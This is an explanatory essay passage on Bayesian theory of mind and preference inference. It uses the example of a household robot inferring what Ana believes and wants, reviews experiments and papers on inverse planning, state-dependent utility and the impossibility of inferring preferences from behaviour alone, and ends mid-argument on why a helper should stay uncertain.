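When Ana opens A, the robot multiplies each explanation's probability of 0.25 by 0.9 or 0.1 and rescales, which makes two of the explanations nine times as likely as the other two. But the probability that she wants tea is still 0.45 + 0.05 = 0.5, and so is the probability that she thought the tea was in A. The robot has learned which combinations of belief and desire are more likely, but nothing about either one separately.

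Ana then sees the coffee, so she knows where both drinks are, whatever she thought before. She leaves for B with probability 0.9 if she wants tea and 0.1 if she wants coffee. Once she leaves for B, the probability that she wanted tea is 0.81 + 0.09 = 0.90, and the probability that she had thought the tea was in A is 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82.

Her leaving is direct evidence only about what she wants, because her original belief no longer affects what she does. It still changes the robot's estimate of that belief, because the robot learned when she opened A that if she wanted tea, she probably expected to find it there. The robot therefore has to infer her desire and belief jointly. If it had kept a separate running estimate of each, both would have been 0.5 after the first step, and the connection between them would have been lost. After the second step, its estimate that she wanted tea would be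 0.9, but its estimate of her belief would still be 0.5.

The answer comes too late to stop Ana from opening the wrong cupboard. To help sooner, the robot needs other evidence, which it often has. If it saw that she was out when her flatmate moved the tea, it might start with a probability of 0.8 that she thinks the tea is in A. Her reaching for A then raises the probability that she wants tea from 0.5 to 0.74. So tracking what someone has seen also helps a robot work out what they want.

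### The food-truck experiments

To find out whether people reason in a similar way, Baker and colleagues made short animations of a student looking for lunch. A Korean, a Lebanese and a Mexican food truck sometimes visit his campus, but there are only two parking spots, and one may be empty. As he leaves his office, he can see the Korean truck in the near spot, but a building hides the far one. In one animation, he walks past the Korean truck and round the building, sees the Lebanese truck, and goes back to the Korean one.

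People who watched the animation judged that the student liked Mexican food best and Lebanese food least. They also thought he had expected to find the Mexican truck behind the building, although none appears in the animation. The model produces the same judgments. The student passed the Korean truck, so he was hoping for something better, and he turned away from the Lebanese truck, so he had been hoping for the Mexican one.

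The researchers made 78 animations with different buildings, starting points, trucks and routes. Sixteen people rated how much the student liked each truck and what, before setting off, he had thought was in the far spot. The researchers left out five animations in which no beliefs and desires would have made his route sensible, then compared people's average ratings for the other 73 with those from the full model and three simpler ones. The table gives the correlations, where 1 means the two sets of ratings rise and fall exactly together and 0 means they have no linear relationship.

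| Model | What it leaves out | Desires | Beliefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | Nothing | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| True belief | False beliefs: the student always knows where the trucks are | 0.72 | −0.02 |
| No cost | The effort of walking | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| Motion heuristic | Mental states: it uses only the direction in which he moves | 0.62 | 0.77 |

Removing false beliefs made the model worse at judging desires as well. Without them, the model assumes the student already knew that the Lebanese truck was behind the building, so it cannot explain his detour as a search for Mexican food. Similarly, a long walk to a spot he cannot see suggests a strong hope of finding something good there, but only if walking takes effort.

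The researchers fitted the motion heuristic to participants' ratings to estimate how strongly people link the student's movement towards a spot with a belief that a truck is there. The heuristic predicted the belief ratings about as well as the full model did, so those ratings alone don't show that people were reasoning about the student's mind. The evidence that they were comes from the desire ratings, where the heuristic did worse than every other model, and from a second experiment.

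In the second experiment, 176 people saw the route that someone took but not the three food carts he was looking for. They knew that he preferred Afghan food to Burmese and Burmese to Colombian, and that the Afghan and Burmese carts might be closed. They had to work out where each cart was. In one case, he looked at the north spot, walked to the west spot, and went back to the north one. Most people concluded that the Burmese cart was in the north and the Afghan cart was in the west. The Afghan cart must have been closed, or he would have stopped there. The full model's correlation with people's answers was 0.91, while the heuristic's was 0.61, even though the heuristic had 48 adjustable weights. A robot could reason this way about places it cannot see into. If Ana says she wants tea, looks in a cupboard and closes it again, the tea probably isn't there.

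The correlation of 0.91 for desires in the first experiment is less impressive than it looks, because the model mostly predicted differences between seven types of animation. In one type, for example, the student goes straight to the near truck, and in another the student checks the far spot and comes back. People's ratings of the student's desires differed a lot between types but very little within them, and the model did not predict the small differences within a type. For beliefs, the model also predicted some of the variation within each type.

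The 2011 paper, which seems to report the same experiment, tested another simplified model in which the student starts with a belief about the far spot and never updates it, even after looking. This model's correlations were 0.61 for desires and 0.39 for beliefs, compared with 0.90 and 0.76 for the full model, so it also matters that a model lets people update their beliefs based on what they see.

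In both papers, the full model matched people's judgements of beliefs less closely than their judgements of desires. Baker and colleagues suggest that beliefs are harder to infer from behaviour. Someone who wants a drink reaches for the glass, but no movement shows as directly what she thinks is in it.

Baker and colleagues claim that people's conclusions about beliefs and desires depend on each other, but not that people carry out the full calculation in their heads. Someone watching the student might instead first work out what he wants, treating all his possible beliefs as equally likely, and then use the answer to work out what he believed.

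### Agreement with people is not accuracy

All these correlations measure how well a model agrees with human observers. The student is a triangle moving across a screen and has no beliefs or desires against which to check the observers' judgements. The experiments therefore support a theory of how people judge one another, but do not show that those judgements are correct.

Baker and colleagues acknowledge that people may expect others to be more rational than they are. If so, the model could describe our judgements of other people accurately even when those judgements are wrong. They think this is less of a risk for simple tasks such as walking to get food, which people probably plan efficiently. A household robot with this model might understand Ana about as well as an attentive visitor would, but it would also make the same mistakes.

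Ying, Truong and colleagues (2025) ran into the same problem in *Language-Informed Synthesis of Rational Agent Models*, which reused the food-truck animations to test a newer program. They say such questions have no correct answer, so they scored the program on how closely its ratings matched people's.

One way to check the accuracy of inferences about mental states is to simulate people whose mental states are known. In *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*, Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026) did this with pedestrians in a simulated town with 24 places to visit. Each pedestrian had preferences among six kinds of place and a list of the places it believed were open. The researchers then trained a program to infer both from the pedestrians' routes. One clue the program uses is a change of habit. For example, someone who has stopped going to a café they often visited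 may think it has closed.

Doering and colleagues point out that records of real people's movements do not include labels for what those people believed. Without labels, nobody can tell whether a program has inferred beliefs or has just learned a pattern of behaviour that tends to go with them. Their simulation provides these labels, but its pedestrians choose their destinations exactly as the program assumes, and real people may not.

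### Adding plans

In Bayesian theory of mind, each action follows directly from what the person believes and wants at that moment. The model has no variable for a plan she has settled on, which Bratman considered a third kind of state. Baker and colleagues say in the 2011 paper that they did not try to separate general desires from particular goals or intentions. Their model can predict the student's route without representing a decision to find out what was behind the building or a later decision to go back, although it is natural to describe the route in those terms.

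Plans matter more when someone has planned badly. Suppose Ana takes the tea to the kettle and then has to walk four steps back for a cup she could have picked up on the way. If the robot treats each wasted step as a separate slip with a probability of 0.1, the probability of all four is 0.0001. It will probably reject making tea as her goal and look for one that makes her route efficient. But if the robot allows a probability of 0.2 that she would plan only as far as the kettle, that one oversight explains all four steps. A false belief would not explain them, because she knew where the cup was.

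Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, built a model of people who plan in this limited way. "Boundedly rational" means that they try to plan well but can only think so far ahead. In the model, a person acts as follows:

1. She has a goal and starts looking for a way to reach it.
2. She considers possible next situations until she reaches a limit, which the model draws at random. Very short and very long searches are both unlikely.
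3. She adopts a partial plan that leads to a promising situation.
4. She follows this plan without rethinking it until it runs out or something unexpected happens. Then she plans again.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call these partial plans intentions and cite Bratman. Like his intentions, they are incomplete and save the person from reconsidering at every step. Bratman also thought a person's intentions should fit together, but the person in the model has only one goal, so her plan never has to fit with other plans.

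The observer's task is to infer the goal by considering the plans that the person might be following. If the observer can see everything that happens, the calculation is

$$P(g \mid s_{1:t}, a_{1:t}) \propto P(g) \sum_{p_{1:t}} \prod_{\tau=1}^{t} P(a_\tau \mid s_\tau, p_\tau)\, P(p_\tau \mid s_\tau, p_{\tau-1}, g)$$

Here *g* is the goal, and *s<sub>τ</sub>*, *a<sub>τ</sub>* and *p<sub>τ</sub>* are the situation, the action and the plan at step *τ*. The last factor is the probability that someone with goal *g* and this earlier plan would now have plan *p<sub>τ</sub>*. The factor before it is the probability that she would act as she did if she followed that plan. The sum is over every sequence of plans she might have had.

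There are far too many sequences to check, so the researchers' program, Sequential Inverse Plan Search, works with a sample of guesses. Each guess pairs a possible goal with a plan the person might be following. When she acts, the program gives more weight to the guesses that predicted her action. It extends a guessed plan only when that plan has run out or no longer fits the situation. Older methods had to compute the best action in every situation for every possible goal before they could start.

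The researchers tested the program on a maze in which a figure collects keys to reach one of three gems. Each key opens one door and then disappears. In one test, the figure wants the blue gem, which is behind more than one locked door. It uses its first key on the nearest of these doors, without first collecting two other keys it needs, and gets stuck. The program still infers that the figure wanted the blue gem, because someone who looked only a few steps ahead would have opened that door.

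Eight people also guessed the figure's goal on ten routes, six of which were inefficient or ended in failure. The program's estimates correlated with theirs at 0.89, compared with 0.51 for an older method that treats errors as random slips in single actions. On one route where the figure turned back for a key, the older method kept favouring the wrong gem because it assigned a fairly high probability to the figure undoing its own steps by accident. This was a pilot study, with too few people to draw strong conclusions about human judgement in general.

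Unlike the food-truck animations, these games had a true goal to check guesses against. On routes from five human players, the program's best guess three-quarters of the way through was right for 79 per cent of routes in the maze and 73 per cent in a game of spelling words with blocks, which had five possible goals. But in a simulated taxi game with only 125 possible situations, the older method was faster and, late in the route, more accurate.

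The figure in the maze can see everything, so all its mistakes are planning mistakes. The 2020 model can therefore explain why Ana went back for a cup, but not why she looked for the tea in the wrong cupboard. The 2017 model can explain her looking in the wrong cupboard, but not her going back for the cup. Ying and colleagues extended the 2020 program to infer goals, beliefs, the strength of desires and the perceived cost of actions together. However, they don't list plans as a separate mental state, and they returned to the noisy-rational rule for choosing each action. Doering and colleagues do include an intention, but it is only the pedestrian's chosen destination. A robot using this approach could represent that Ana was heading for cupboard A, but not that she meant to wipe the table before making tea.

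### Making inference fast enough to help

Inverse planning is slow because the program has to solve a planning problem for each explanation it considers. With ten possible goals and 20 possible beliefs, it has to plan for 200 combinations, and it may have to update those plans every time the person moves. If a helper takes a minute to work out what Ana wants, it will be too late to help her.

Some researchers have reduced the computation that the planning itself requires. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024) builds on the limited planners of Zhi-Xuan and colleagues. Its program keeps the results of earlier searches and improves them a little at each step. It also generates goals to test from what it observes, rather than using a fixed list. In the block game, for example, if a player puts "i" on top of "n", the program might test whether the player is spelling "pink".

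Other work makes these models easier to build. Chandra, Ragan-Kelley and colleagues (2026), in *Theories of Mind as Domain-Specific Languages of Thought*, observe that each Bayesian model so far describes one situation, such as a student choosing between food trucks. They compare such a model to a diagram of a single circuit, which is not a theory of electromagnetism. Researchers can model new situations in their programming language, memo, using commands such as "knows", "wants" and "chooses". The models run on graphics processors, which makes the calculations much faster. Ying and colleagues instead had a language model write a description of each situation from text and pictures, then passed it to a program that did the Bayesian calculation. When the language model answered questions from the same description without the Bayesian program, its answers were much less like people's.

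A language model can also do some of the planner's work. *Overcoming Multi-step Complexity in Multimodal Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (Zhang, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025) keeps the step-by-step Bayesian updates but uses a language model to estimate how likely each action would be, given a goal and a belief. Large models contain more knowledge about everyday life, but they are expensive to train for this task. The method therefore trains a small model, divides its probability for each action by that of an untrained copy, and multiplies the large model's probability by the result. If training doubled the small model's probability that someone would look in the fridge, the large model's probability for that action would also double, before rescaling. This avoids retraining the large model, but the program still has to evaluate each hypothesis at each step.

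Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *MindZero*, moved most of the work into training. They trained small language models to go directly from a person's behaviour to a list of possible mental states, each with a probability. Nobody had to label the training data with what people really believed or wanted. During training, a separate evaluator estimated how likely the person's actions would be under each hypothesis. The evaluator was a planner in a simple grid world and another language model in a simulated home. The model's reward was

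$$R = \sum_{i=1}^{N} q_i \log\big(P(a_{1:t} \mid m_i, s_{1:t})\,P(m_i)\big) - \sum_{i=1}^{N} q_i \log q_i$$

Here *m<sub>i</sub>* is one of the *N* hypotheses about the person's mental state, and *q<sub>i</sub>* is the probability that the model gives it. The first sum is higher when the model gives more probability to hypotheses that are plausible in themselves and make the observed actions likely. The second part, the entropy, is higher when the model spreads its probability over several hypotheses.

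Ana's example shows what the entropy does. When she opens cupboard A, the correct probabilities for the four combinations are 0.45, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.45. A model that gives these probabilities receives a reward of −0.69, using natural logarithms, which is the highest possible here. A model that is certain that she wants tea and thinks it is in A receives −1.49. Without the entropy, the rewards would be −1.71 and −1.49, so the model would do better by being certain without enough evidence.

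The researchers measured how much these parts mattered by having the trained model guide a helper in the simulated home. With the full method, the helper made a simulated person 19.1 per cent faster at household tasks. The gain fell to 5.2 per cent without the entropy and to 10.3 per cent when the model gave only one hypothesis at a time. Removing the check on whether a goal was plausible reduced the gain only to 17.0 per cent. That check stops the model from inferring that the person wants every object in the house, which would make almost anything she did look purposeful.

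The method also worked with real people. Twelve participants did four household tasks in the simulator, and the helper made them 19.7 per cent faster on average. The same language model without the training made them only 2.6 per cent faster. Google's much larger Gemini-3-Flash made them 23.4 per cent faster, but its advantage over the trained model was not statistically significant. These results show that the help was useful, but not that the model was right about what people believed, since a helper can bring the right plate without knowing why someone went to the wrong cupboard for it.

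Zhang and colleagues note that the model slows down over time because its input gets longer as the person does more. Training without labels also makes the model depend on the assumptions built into the evaluator. If one of these is that people always take the shortest route, the model will learn to explain Ana's detours by desires she does not have. Even a perfect evaluator could not determine whether she wanted tea or coffee when she opened cupboard A, because both explanations made her action equally likely.

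## Why behaviour may not settle what someone believes and wants

When Ana opened cupboard A, the robot could not tell whether she wanted tea or coffee, but it could make a good guess once she left for B. Other ambiguities remain however long the robot watches. One follows from the definition of expected utility, and another arises if the robot allows that Ana may plan badly.

### Trading belief against desire

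Suppose Ana's flatmate sometimes throws out her usual tea and buys a new kind. Either the usual tea is in cupboard A and B is empty, or the new tea is in B and A is empty. Ana has time to open only one cupboard, and she opens A. Here are two explanations:

| | Chance that the usual tea is in A | Chance that the new tea is in B | Worth of finding the usual tea | Worth of finding the new tea | Expected utility of A | Expected utility of B |
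|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading 1 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1 | 3 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Reading 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.375 |

On the first reading, Ana would love to find the new tea but doubts it is there. On the second, she thinks there is an even chance it is there but cares less about finding it. Opening A is better on both readings, by the same ratio of 4 to 3.

To get from the first reading to the second, we pick a positive factor for each state of the world, here 1 and 4. We multiply each state's probability by its factor, which gives 0.8 and 0.8, and rescale these to 0.5 and 0.5. Then we divide the utilities in each state by the same factor, so 3 becomes 0.75. The factors cancel:

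$$\sum_s p(s)\,u_s(a) = Z \sum_s \frac{k_s\,p(s)}{Z} \cdot \frac{u_s(a)}{k_s}, \qquad Z = \sum_s k_s\,p(s)$$

Here *p*(*s*) is the probability of state *s*, *u<sub>s</sub>*(*a*) is the utility of action *a* in that state, and *k<sub>s</sub>* is the factor. *Z* is the same for every action (1.6 in this example), so the actions rank in the same order whatever factors we choose.

If Ana chooses by the noisy-rational rule, shrinking all her expected utilities would make her look less decisive, but a larger β would offset this. Tsakas (2022), in *Belief identification with state-dependent utilities*, avoids this shrinking by multiplying the utilities in each state by the old probability divided by the new one, which leaves the expected utilities unchanged. Finding the usual tea is then worth 1.6 and finding the new tea 1.2, and the expected utilities are again 0.8 and 0.6.

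The robot could not settle the matter just by putting both teas in front of Ana. Her choice would rule out a version of the second reading in which she likes the new tea a little less than her usual one. But the recipe divides the value of everything she could get in a state by the same number. If her flatmate has replaced the tea, the second reading makes the usual tea worth 0.25 to her and the new tea 0.75, so she would still take the new one. The two readings differ only in how much anything matters to her in that state. It would be odd for Ana to care less about all drinks because her flatmate had replaced the tea, but the robot can rule this out only by assuming something about her.

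### Ramsey's coin and Savage's assumption

Frank Ramsey, a British philosopher and mathematician, proposed a way to measure belief and desire together in his 1926 essay *Truth and Probability*. He started with an "ethically neutral" proposition, one whose truth makes no difference in itself to how much the person values anything. For most people, a coin landing heads is an example.

Suppose Ana prefers tea to coffee but doesn't mind whether she gets "tea if heads, coffee if tails" or the reverse. She must then give heads a probability of 1/2, so we can use the coin to measure her utilities. We set tea at 10 and water at 0. If she likes coffee for certain exactly as much as a coin toss between tea and water, coffee is worth 5 to her. We can then use these utilities to measure her other beliefs. If she likes coffee for certain exactly as much as "tea if it is raining, water if not", she thinks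 there is a 50 per cent chance of rain.

The last step fails if Ana enjoys tea more when it rains. Ramsey dealt with this by treating "tea in the rain" as an outcome with its own value. But to measure that value, someone would have to offer her bets in which a coin decides the weather. His method also needs many carefully chosen bets, but a household robot mostly sees whatever choices come up.

The American statistician Leonard Savage built his theory of subjective probability in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) on a simpler assumption, state-independent utility, which means that an outcome is worth the same in every state. This rules out the factor of 4, because a cup of tea cannot be worth less when the flatmate has been shopping. If Ana would rather have "a biscuit if the tea is in A" than "a biscuit if it is in B", she must think the tea is more likely to be in A.

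The assumption is reasonable for biscuits but fails when people care about the state itself. Tsakas adapts an example from letters between Savage and the mathematician Robert Aumann. A man is paralysed by an illness, and his wife privately gives him a 10 per cent chance of recovering within a year. An insurer offers her a policy that pays $100,000 if he stays paralysed, and she will pay at most $10,000 for it. If we assumed that her utility was state-independent and that she was not averse to risk, we would conclude that she gives him a 90 per cent chance of recovering. In fact she values money 81 times as much if he recovers, because they could enjoy it together. An employer who would renew the husband's contract only if his chances were above 80 per cent would draw the wrong conclusion from her choice.

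Paying her for an accurate forecast does not solve the problem. Under a common payment rule, she would do best by reporting 90 per cent, because she cares most about being paid if he recovers. Savage admitted to Aumann that the problem was serious, but said he was "willing to live with it until something better comes along."

### State-dependent utility

Economists have since looked for ways to measure beliefs when utility depends on the state. Each needs more than ordinary choices between bets:

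- Jacques Drèze, from 1961, considered people who can influence which state comes about. What they do to bring it about gives evidence of how much they value it.
- Peter Fishburn (1973) used comparisons between prizes that a person would receive under different conditions. Edi Karni and colleagues (1983) had people imagine that they had been given the probabilities.
- Jay Lu (2019) used the way a person's choices shift when she receives new information.

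Tsakas says that none of these has become standard, partly because the data they need are complicated. In his own method, the wife bets on something in which she has no stake. Suppose her husband is in a trial where he has a 50 per cent chance of getting a new drug and otherwise gets a placebo. She bets on which he received, once supposing that he recovers and once supposing that he does not. Given that he has recovered, she doesn't care which pill it was, so money is worth the same to her whether he got the drug or the placebo.

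Suppose her bets show that she gives a probability of 0.2 that he received the placebo if he recovers, and 0.6 if he does not. Weighted by how likely she thinks each outcome is, these must average to 0.5, her overall probability that he received the placebo, so her overall probability of recovery is 0.25. By Bayes' rule, her probability that he recovers if given the placebo is 0.2 × 0.25 / 0.5 = 0.1. Since the placebo does nothing, this is also the probability of recovery she held before anyone mentioned the trial.

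Tsakas's method still assumes that the person has no stake in the pill itself, which bets over the original states cannot test. Its advantage is that the researcher can choose something in which the person plausibly has no stake. *Identification of misreported beliefs* (2021), an earlier version of the paper, similarly points out that in Savage's approach, choices can show whether some state-independent utility would fit a person's behaviour, but not whether she really has that utility.

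Some theorists reply that none of this matters, because all the readings predict the same bets. That is a good answer if you only want to predict bets, but it doesn't help the husband's employer, who wants to know what the wife thinks will happen.

### Charity

Donald Davidson, whose account of acting for a reason appeared earlier, took up a harder version of the problem in *Radical Interpretation* (1973), where an interpreter has to work out both what a stranger's words mean and what the stranger believes. He later added desires, drawing on Ramsey. The interpreter sees only which sentences the stranger accepts or prefers to be true, and many combinations of meaning and belief would fit. Davidson's answer was a principle of charity, under which the interpreter should assume that the stranger is mostly consistent and mostly right about the world, by the interpreter's own standards.

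The robot can interpret Ana charitably and still think she is wrong about where the tea is. Davidson allowed for errors that can be explained, and Ana wasn't there when her flatmate moved the tea, which explains her error well. But charity can mislead an interpreter whose own beliefs are wrong, or who doesn't know what the other person has seen.

Economists often make a strong assumption of the same kind, called rational expectations, that people's beliefs about the consequences of their actions match the real probabilities. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey how economists and computer scientists infer preferences from choices made over time, and explain why some assumption like this is necessary. Consider a person with three possible actions in each of ten situations. Complete knowledge of her behaviour supplies 20 independent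 numbers, but by their count it takes 321 to specify her rewards, patience and beliefs about consequences.

When researchers know what someone wants, they can work out what that person believes. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis players in which researchers assumed that each server simply wanted to win the game. The researchers could then use where the players aimed to infer how likely each player thought a serve in each direction was to succeed.

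Even if the robot knows everything Ana believes, her rewards can remain ambiguous. She might get a reward only for having tea, or she might also gain a bonus for each step towards the kettle and lose it for each step back. If the researcher sets the bonuses correctly, both possibilities predict the same behaviour. Their predictions differ when the flatmate moves the kettle and Ana knows it, because the second still includes bonuses for the steps that used to lead there. Rawat and Rust cite a proof that watching someone in two sufficiently different environments can reveal that person's rewards up to a constant. The proof assumes that the person plans well in both.

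### When the person may plan badly

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption. They use "planner" for whatever turns a person's rewards into behaviour, including her biases, forgetfulness and false beliefs. If *R* is her reward function, *p* her planner and π her policy (what she does in every situation), then *p*(*R*) = π. An observer sees at most π and has to work out both *p* and *R* from it.

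Any reward function can fit any behaviour if we are free to choose the planner. Here are four of the possible ways to interpret Ana's search for tea.

| Reading | Her planner | Her reward |
|---|---|---|
| Sensible | Plans fairly well but is wrong about where the tea is | Having tea |
| Indifferent | Produces the same behaviour whatever she wants | Nothing |
| Greedy | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | Doing exactly what she does, for its own sake |
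| Reversed | Does what a sensible person would do to get the opposite | Going without tea |

Watching Ana for longer won't rule out these readings, since each fits everything she would ever do. Armstrong and Mindermann show how badly a helper could do as a result. Whatever it does, there is some reward function under which it falls short by at least half of the largest possible shortfall.

Scientists usually deal with an excess of hypotheses by preferring simple ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and reward, and they argue that this favours the wrong readings:

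1. Running a planner on its reward produces the policy. A program for any pair that fits can therefore be little shorter than the shortest program for the policy alone.
2. The indifferent reading needs only the policy and an instruction to ignore the reward. The greedy reading is also easy to build from the policy. Both are therefore about as short as a reading can be.
3. A sensible reading has to contain more than the policy, because it specifies which of her actions are mistakes and how serious they are.
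4. The reversed reading adds two minus signs to the sensible one, so it is almost exactly as simple.

The third step is the least secure. Armstrong and Mindermann state it as a conjecture and support it with examples. In one, an irrelevant number changes how much people will pay for goods, apparently more for chocolate than for wine. A sensible reading of their behaviour must include the size of each such effect. Program length also depends on the programming language, and someone could invent a language in which the right answer is a single symbol. The argument therefore covers only languages that can express basic operations briefly.

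The fourth step does not depend on this conjecture. A robot that preferred simple explanations and assumed nothing else about people would have almost no reason to think that Ana wants tea rather than wants to go without it.

### Replies to the argument

Armstrong and Mindermann suggest that preferences might still be learned from enough data combined with a few modest normative assumptions, their term for assumptions that do not come from observing behaviour alone. People must already share some of these, because they judge each other's wishes and mistakes all the time and often agree. For example, assuming that people usually do better than chance at getting what they want would be enough to rule out the reversed reading.

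People's assumptions vary, though. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In another study they cite, people disagreed about which choice was rational and sometimes changed their minds after hearing an argument. A robot that uses its designers' assumptions might misread Ana if she does not share them.

Another reply is that we can learn what someone wants by watching them in varied situations. Armstrong's post *Figuring out what Alice wants* discusses this with the example of Alice, who calls Bob's bet in a poker game. She may want money and expect to win, or she may be in love with Bob and expect to lose to him. We could find out by watching how she responds when he flirts with her, or what she does after glimpsing his cards. Armstrong describes the problem as "impossible in theory, but doable in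 practice". He agrees that watching Alice would work in practice, but only because we already assume that she is like other people. In theory, an agent could love Bob and still behave in every situation exactly like someone who wanted money.

Armstrong proposed that an AI could learn the assumptions people use to interpret one another. A commenter objected that these assumptions are no easier to identify than the preferences themselves. Armstrong accepted this but thought that both could be found by looking inside the mind. Two programs with identical outputs can work differently, and we might attribute different preferences to them. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because it concerns only behaviour. The commenter replied that neuroscience cannot yet identify people's preferences this way, and that even a perfect brain scan would need interpretation. When Alice imagines what Bob wants,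 for example, her brain contains a model of his preferences, and anyone interpreting the scan would have to avoid mistaking them for hers.

The robot could also ask Ana what she wants. The economist Charles Manski argued in 2004 that researchers should measure people's expectations with survey questions as well as inferring them from choices. In Armstrong and Mindermann's framework, an answer is more behaviour, and a strange enough planner could make Ana say "tea" whenever she wants to avoid it. But most people honestly answer simple questions about what they want, and a robot that assumes this can learn a great deal from one question. It should be more careful with her answers about her biases, since people often don't notice their own.

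### Learning from people who make mistakes

A researcher can also model particular human errors and infer them along with beliefs and desires. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, did this for false beliefs and temptation. They modelled temptation as hyperbolic discounting, which divides the value of an outcome *d* steps away by 1 + *kd*, where *k* measures impatience. If *k* = 1 and each step is a day, a person values $110 tomorrow at $55, so she prefers $100 now. But she values $110 in 31 days at $3.44 and $100 in 30 days at $3.23, so she plans to wait for the larger sum, then changes her mind once the $100 is available.

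In one example, a diner walks around a small map looking for lunch. First, he heads for a vegetarian cafe but stops to eat at a doughnut shop on the way, although another doughnut shop was closer to where he started. He may have failed to foresee the temptation, not known that the closer shop was open, or preferred the one he chose. In another case, he takes a long way round to the cafe. He may have been avoiding the doughnuts, or heading for a noodle shop without knowing that it was closed.

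The model assigns a probability to each combination of preferences, beliefs, impatience and random error. When people who saw one of these walks wrote their own explanations, the three most common kinds were the three that the model rated highest. For both walks, people and the model favoured preferences and false beliefs over temptation.

In a further test, the diner ate doughnuts twice and went to the cafe once, by the long route. A program that only counted his choices would infer that he preferred doughnuts. The model gave a probability of 0.59 that he preferred the cafe, and 54 per cent of 50 participants agreed. The margin of error was 7 percentage points, so participants may have been evenly split, but even then many of them did not just count his choices. The diner was not a real person, so his actual preferences could not show who was right. Evans and colleagues said that finding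 a better standard than human judgement was a priority.

Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, studied people who are wrong about what their actions will do. Like the tennis researchers, they avoided much of the ambiguity by starting with tasks in which they knew the person's goal. Their program learned from these tasks what the person seemed to expect each action to do, then used those expectations to infer the person's intentions in new tasks.

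A single known task was not enough to infer someone's beliefs, because if she steered towards only one target, all her actions would fit the belief that every action led straight there. Using several tasks ruled out this explanation, and assuming that her beliefs were fairly close to the truth also helped. In a simulation, a program that learned rewards and beliefs together did better than guessing but much worse than the two-stage method.

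Twelve people then played Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. They crashed often and played as if gravity were weaker than it was. The program inferred that their actions would have made more sense in a slower game. It used this to estimate where a player expected the craft to go after each key press, then fired whichever thruster would actually take it there. With this help, players landed successfully more often and crashed less. Their agreement that "my intended actions were carried out" rose from 2.75 to 5.25 on a scale from 1 to 7. Their agreement that "my actions were carried out" rose from 4.83 to 5.50, which was not statistically significant.

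The help worked, but this does not prove that players believed the game was slower than it was. They may have understood the physics but been unable to react or plan quickly enough, a possibility Reddy and colleagues mention. The program did not need to distinguish false beliefs from limited planning to help, because either way it moved the craft where the player seemed to want it.

Both methods treat the person's way of choosing as fixed. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) drops this assumption and infers rewards from someone who is still learning. This would suit Ana in her first week in a new flat, when a wrong turn is little evidence of what she likes. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) repeats Armstrong and Mindermann's warning and extends the use of known tasks. Its program learns to infer rewards directly from behaviour, using examples where the researchers know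 the rewards, so nobody has to specify how people plan. It can still go wrong if people make different mistakes in new tasks. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) studies what remains ambiguous when people give feedback on an AI system's behaviour.

### Which ambiguities matter to a helper

In the example of Ana and the new tea, the robot might have to choose one cupboard to open for her. The trade-off between belief and desire never changes the order of outcomes within a single state, so if the robot knows where the tea is, both readings lead it to the same cupboard. If it is unsure, it has to weigh her gain in one state against her gain in the other, and the readings may lead it to different cupboards.

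| Robot's probability that the usual tea is in A | Best cupboard if finding the new tea is worth 3 | Best cupboard if finding the new tea is worth 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | A |
| 0.9 | A | A |
| 0.6 | **B** | **A** |
| 0.3 | B | B |
| 0 | B | B |

The readings conflict only when the robot's probability is between about 0.43 and 0.75. The robot could look in the cupboards instead of trying to learn more about Ana's mind.

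In economics, Rawat and Rust report that some predictions about how people would respond to a change hold under every interpretation that fits the data, while others depend on the assumptions. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) applies this idea to AI systems, examining which actions remain possible given that behaviour only partly reveals how a system represents the world.

The ambiguity about planners matters more in some cases than in others. If Ana had no preferences, bringing her tea would do her no harm, so the robot can ignore that reading. If she enjoyed opening the cupboard for its own sake, the robot should let her do it. If she wanted the opposite of what her actions suggest, the robot should hide the tea, but that reading is the easiest to rule out with ordinary assumptions about people.

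All three explanations of why the diner ended up eating doughnuts are believable, but a helper should respond differently to each. If he didn't know that the closer shop was open, the helper should tell him. If he likes the second shop better, he needs no help. If he gave in to temptation, he might be grateful next time for a route that avoids the temptation. Mentioning the closer shop would do little harm even if he already knew it was open, but steering him away from the doughnuts would be intrusive if he had wanted one.

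## Why a helper may need to be uncertain about all three

A robot that cannot settle what Ana believes and wants could still pick the likeliest answer and act on it. This often works, but it fails when a possibility the robot has set aside would have called for different help. The argument for staying uncertain about her beliefs, desires and intentions runs as follows:

1. How much a person gains from help depends on what she wants, what she believes and what she has settled on doing.
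2. A helper's evidence usually leaves several combinations of these open.
3. A helper that fixes one of them at its best guess ignores some combinations, and these may be the ones that would change its choice.
4. So the helper should keep a probability for every combination that could change its choice.

### Three explanations of one walk

Ana is walking towards cupboard A, but the tea is in B. The robot considers three explanations. She may want tea now and think it is in A (probability 0.5). She may want coffee (0.25). Or she may want tea but have decided to clean the table first, and be going to fetch a cloth (0.25). If the robot asks, her answer reveals which explanation is right, and the robot brings the tea only if she wants it now. Asking lowers the value of the outcome by 1.5 because it interrupts her. All the values are made up.

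| | Wants tea now, thinks it is in A | Wants coffee | Wants tea, but cleaning first | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bring the tea | 10 | −4 | −4 | 3.0 |
| Tell her where it is | 6 | −1 | −1 | 2.5 |
| Stay silent | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ask | 8.5 | −1.5 | −1.5 | **3.5** |

The robot's best option is to ask. But suppose it instead assumes something about Ana, rules out the explanation that conflicts with that assumption, and rescales the probabilities of the other two.

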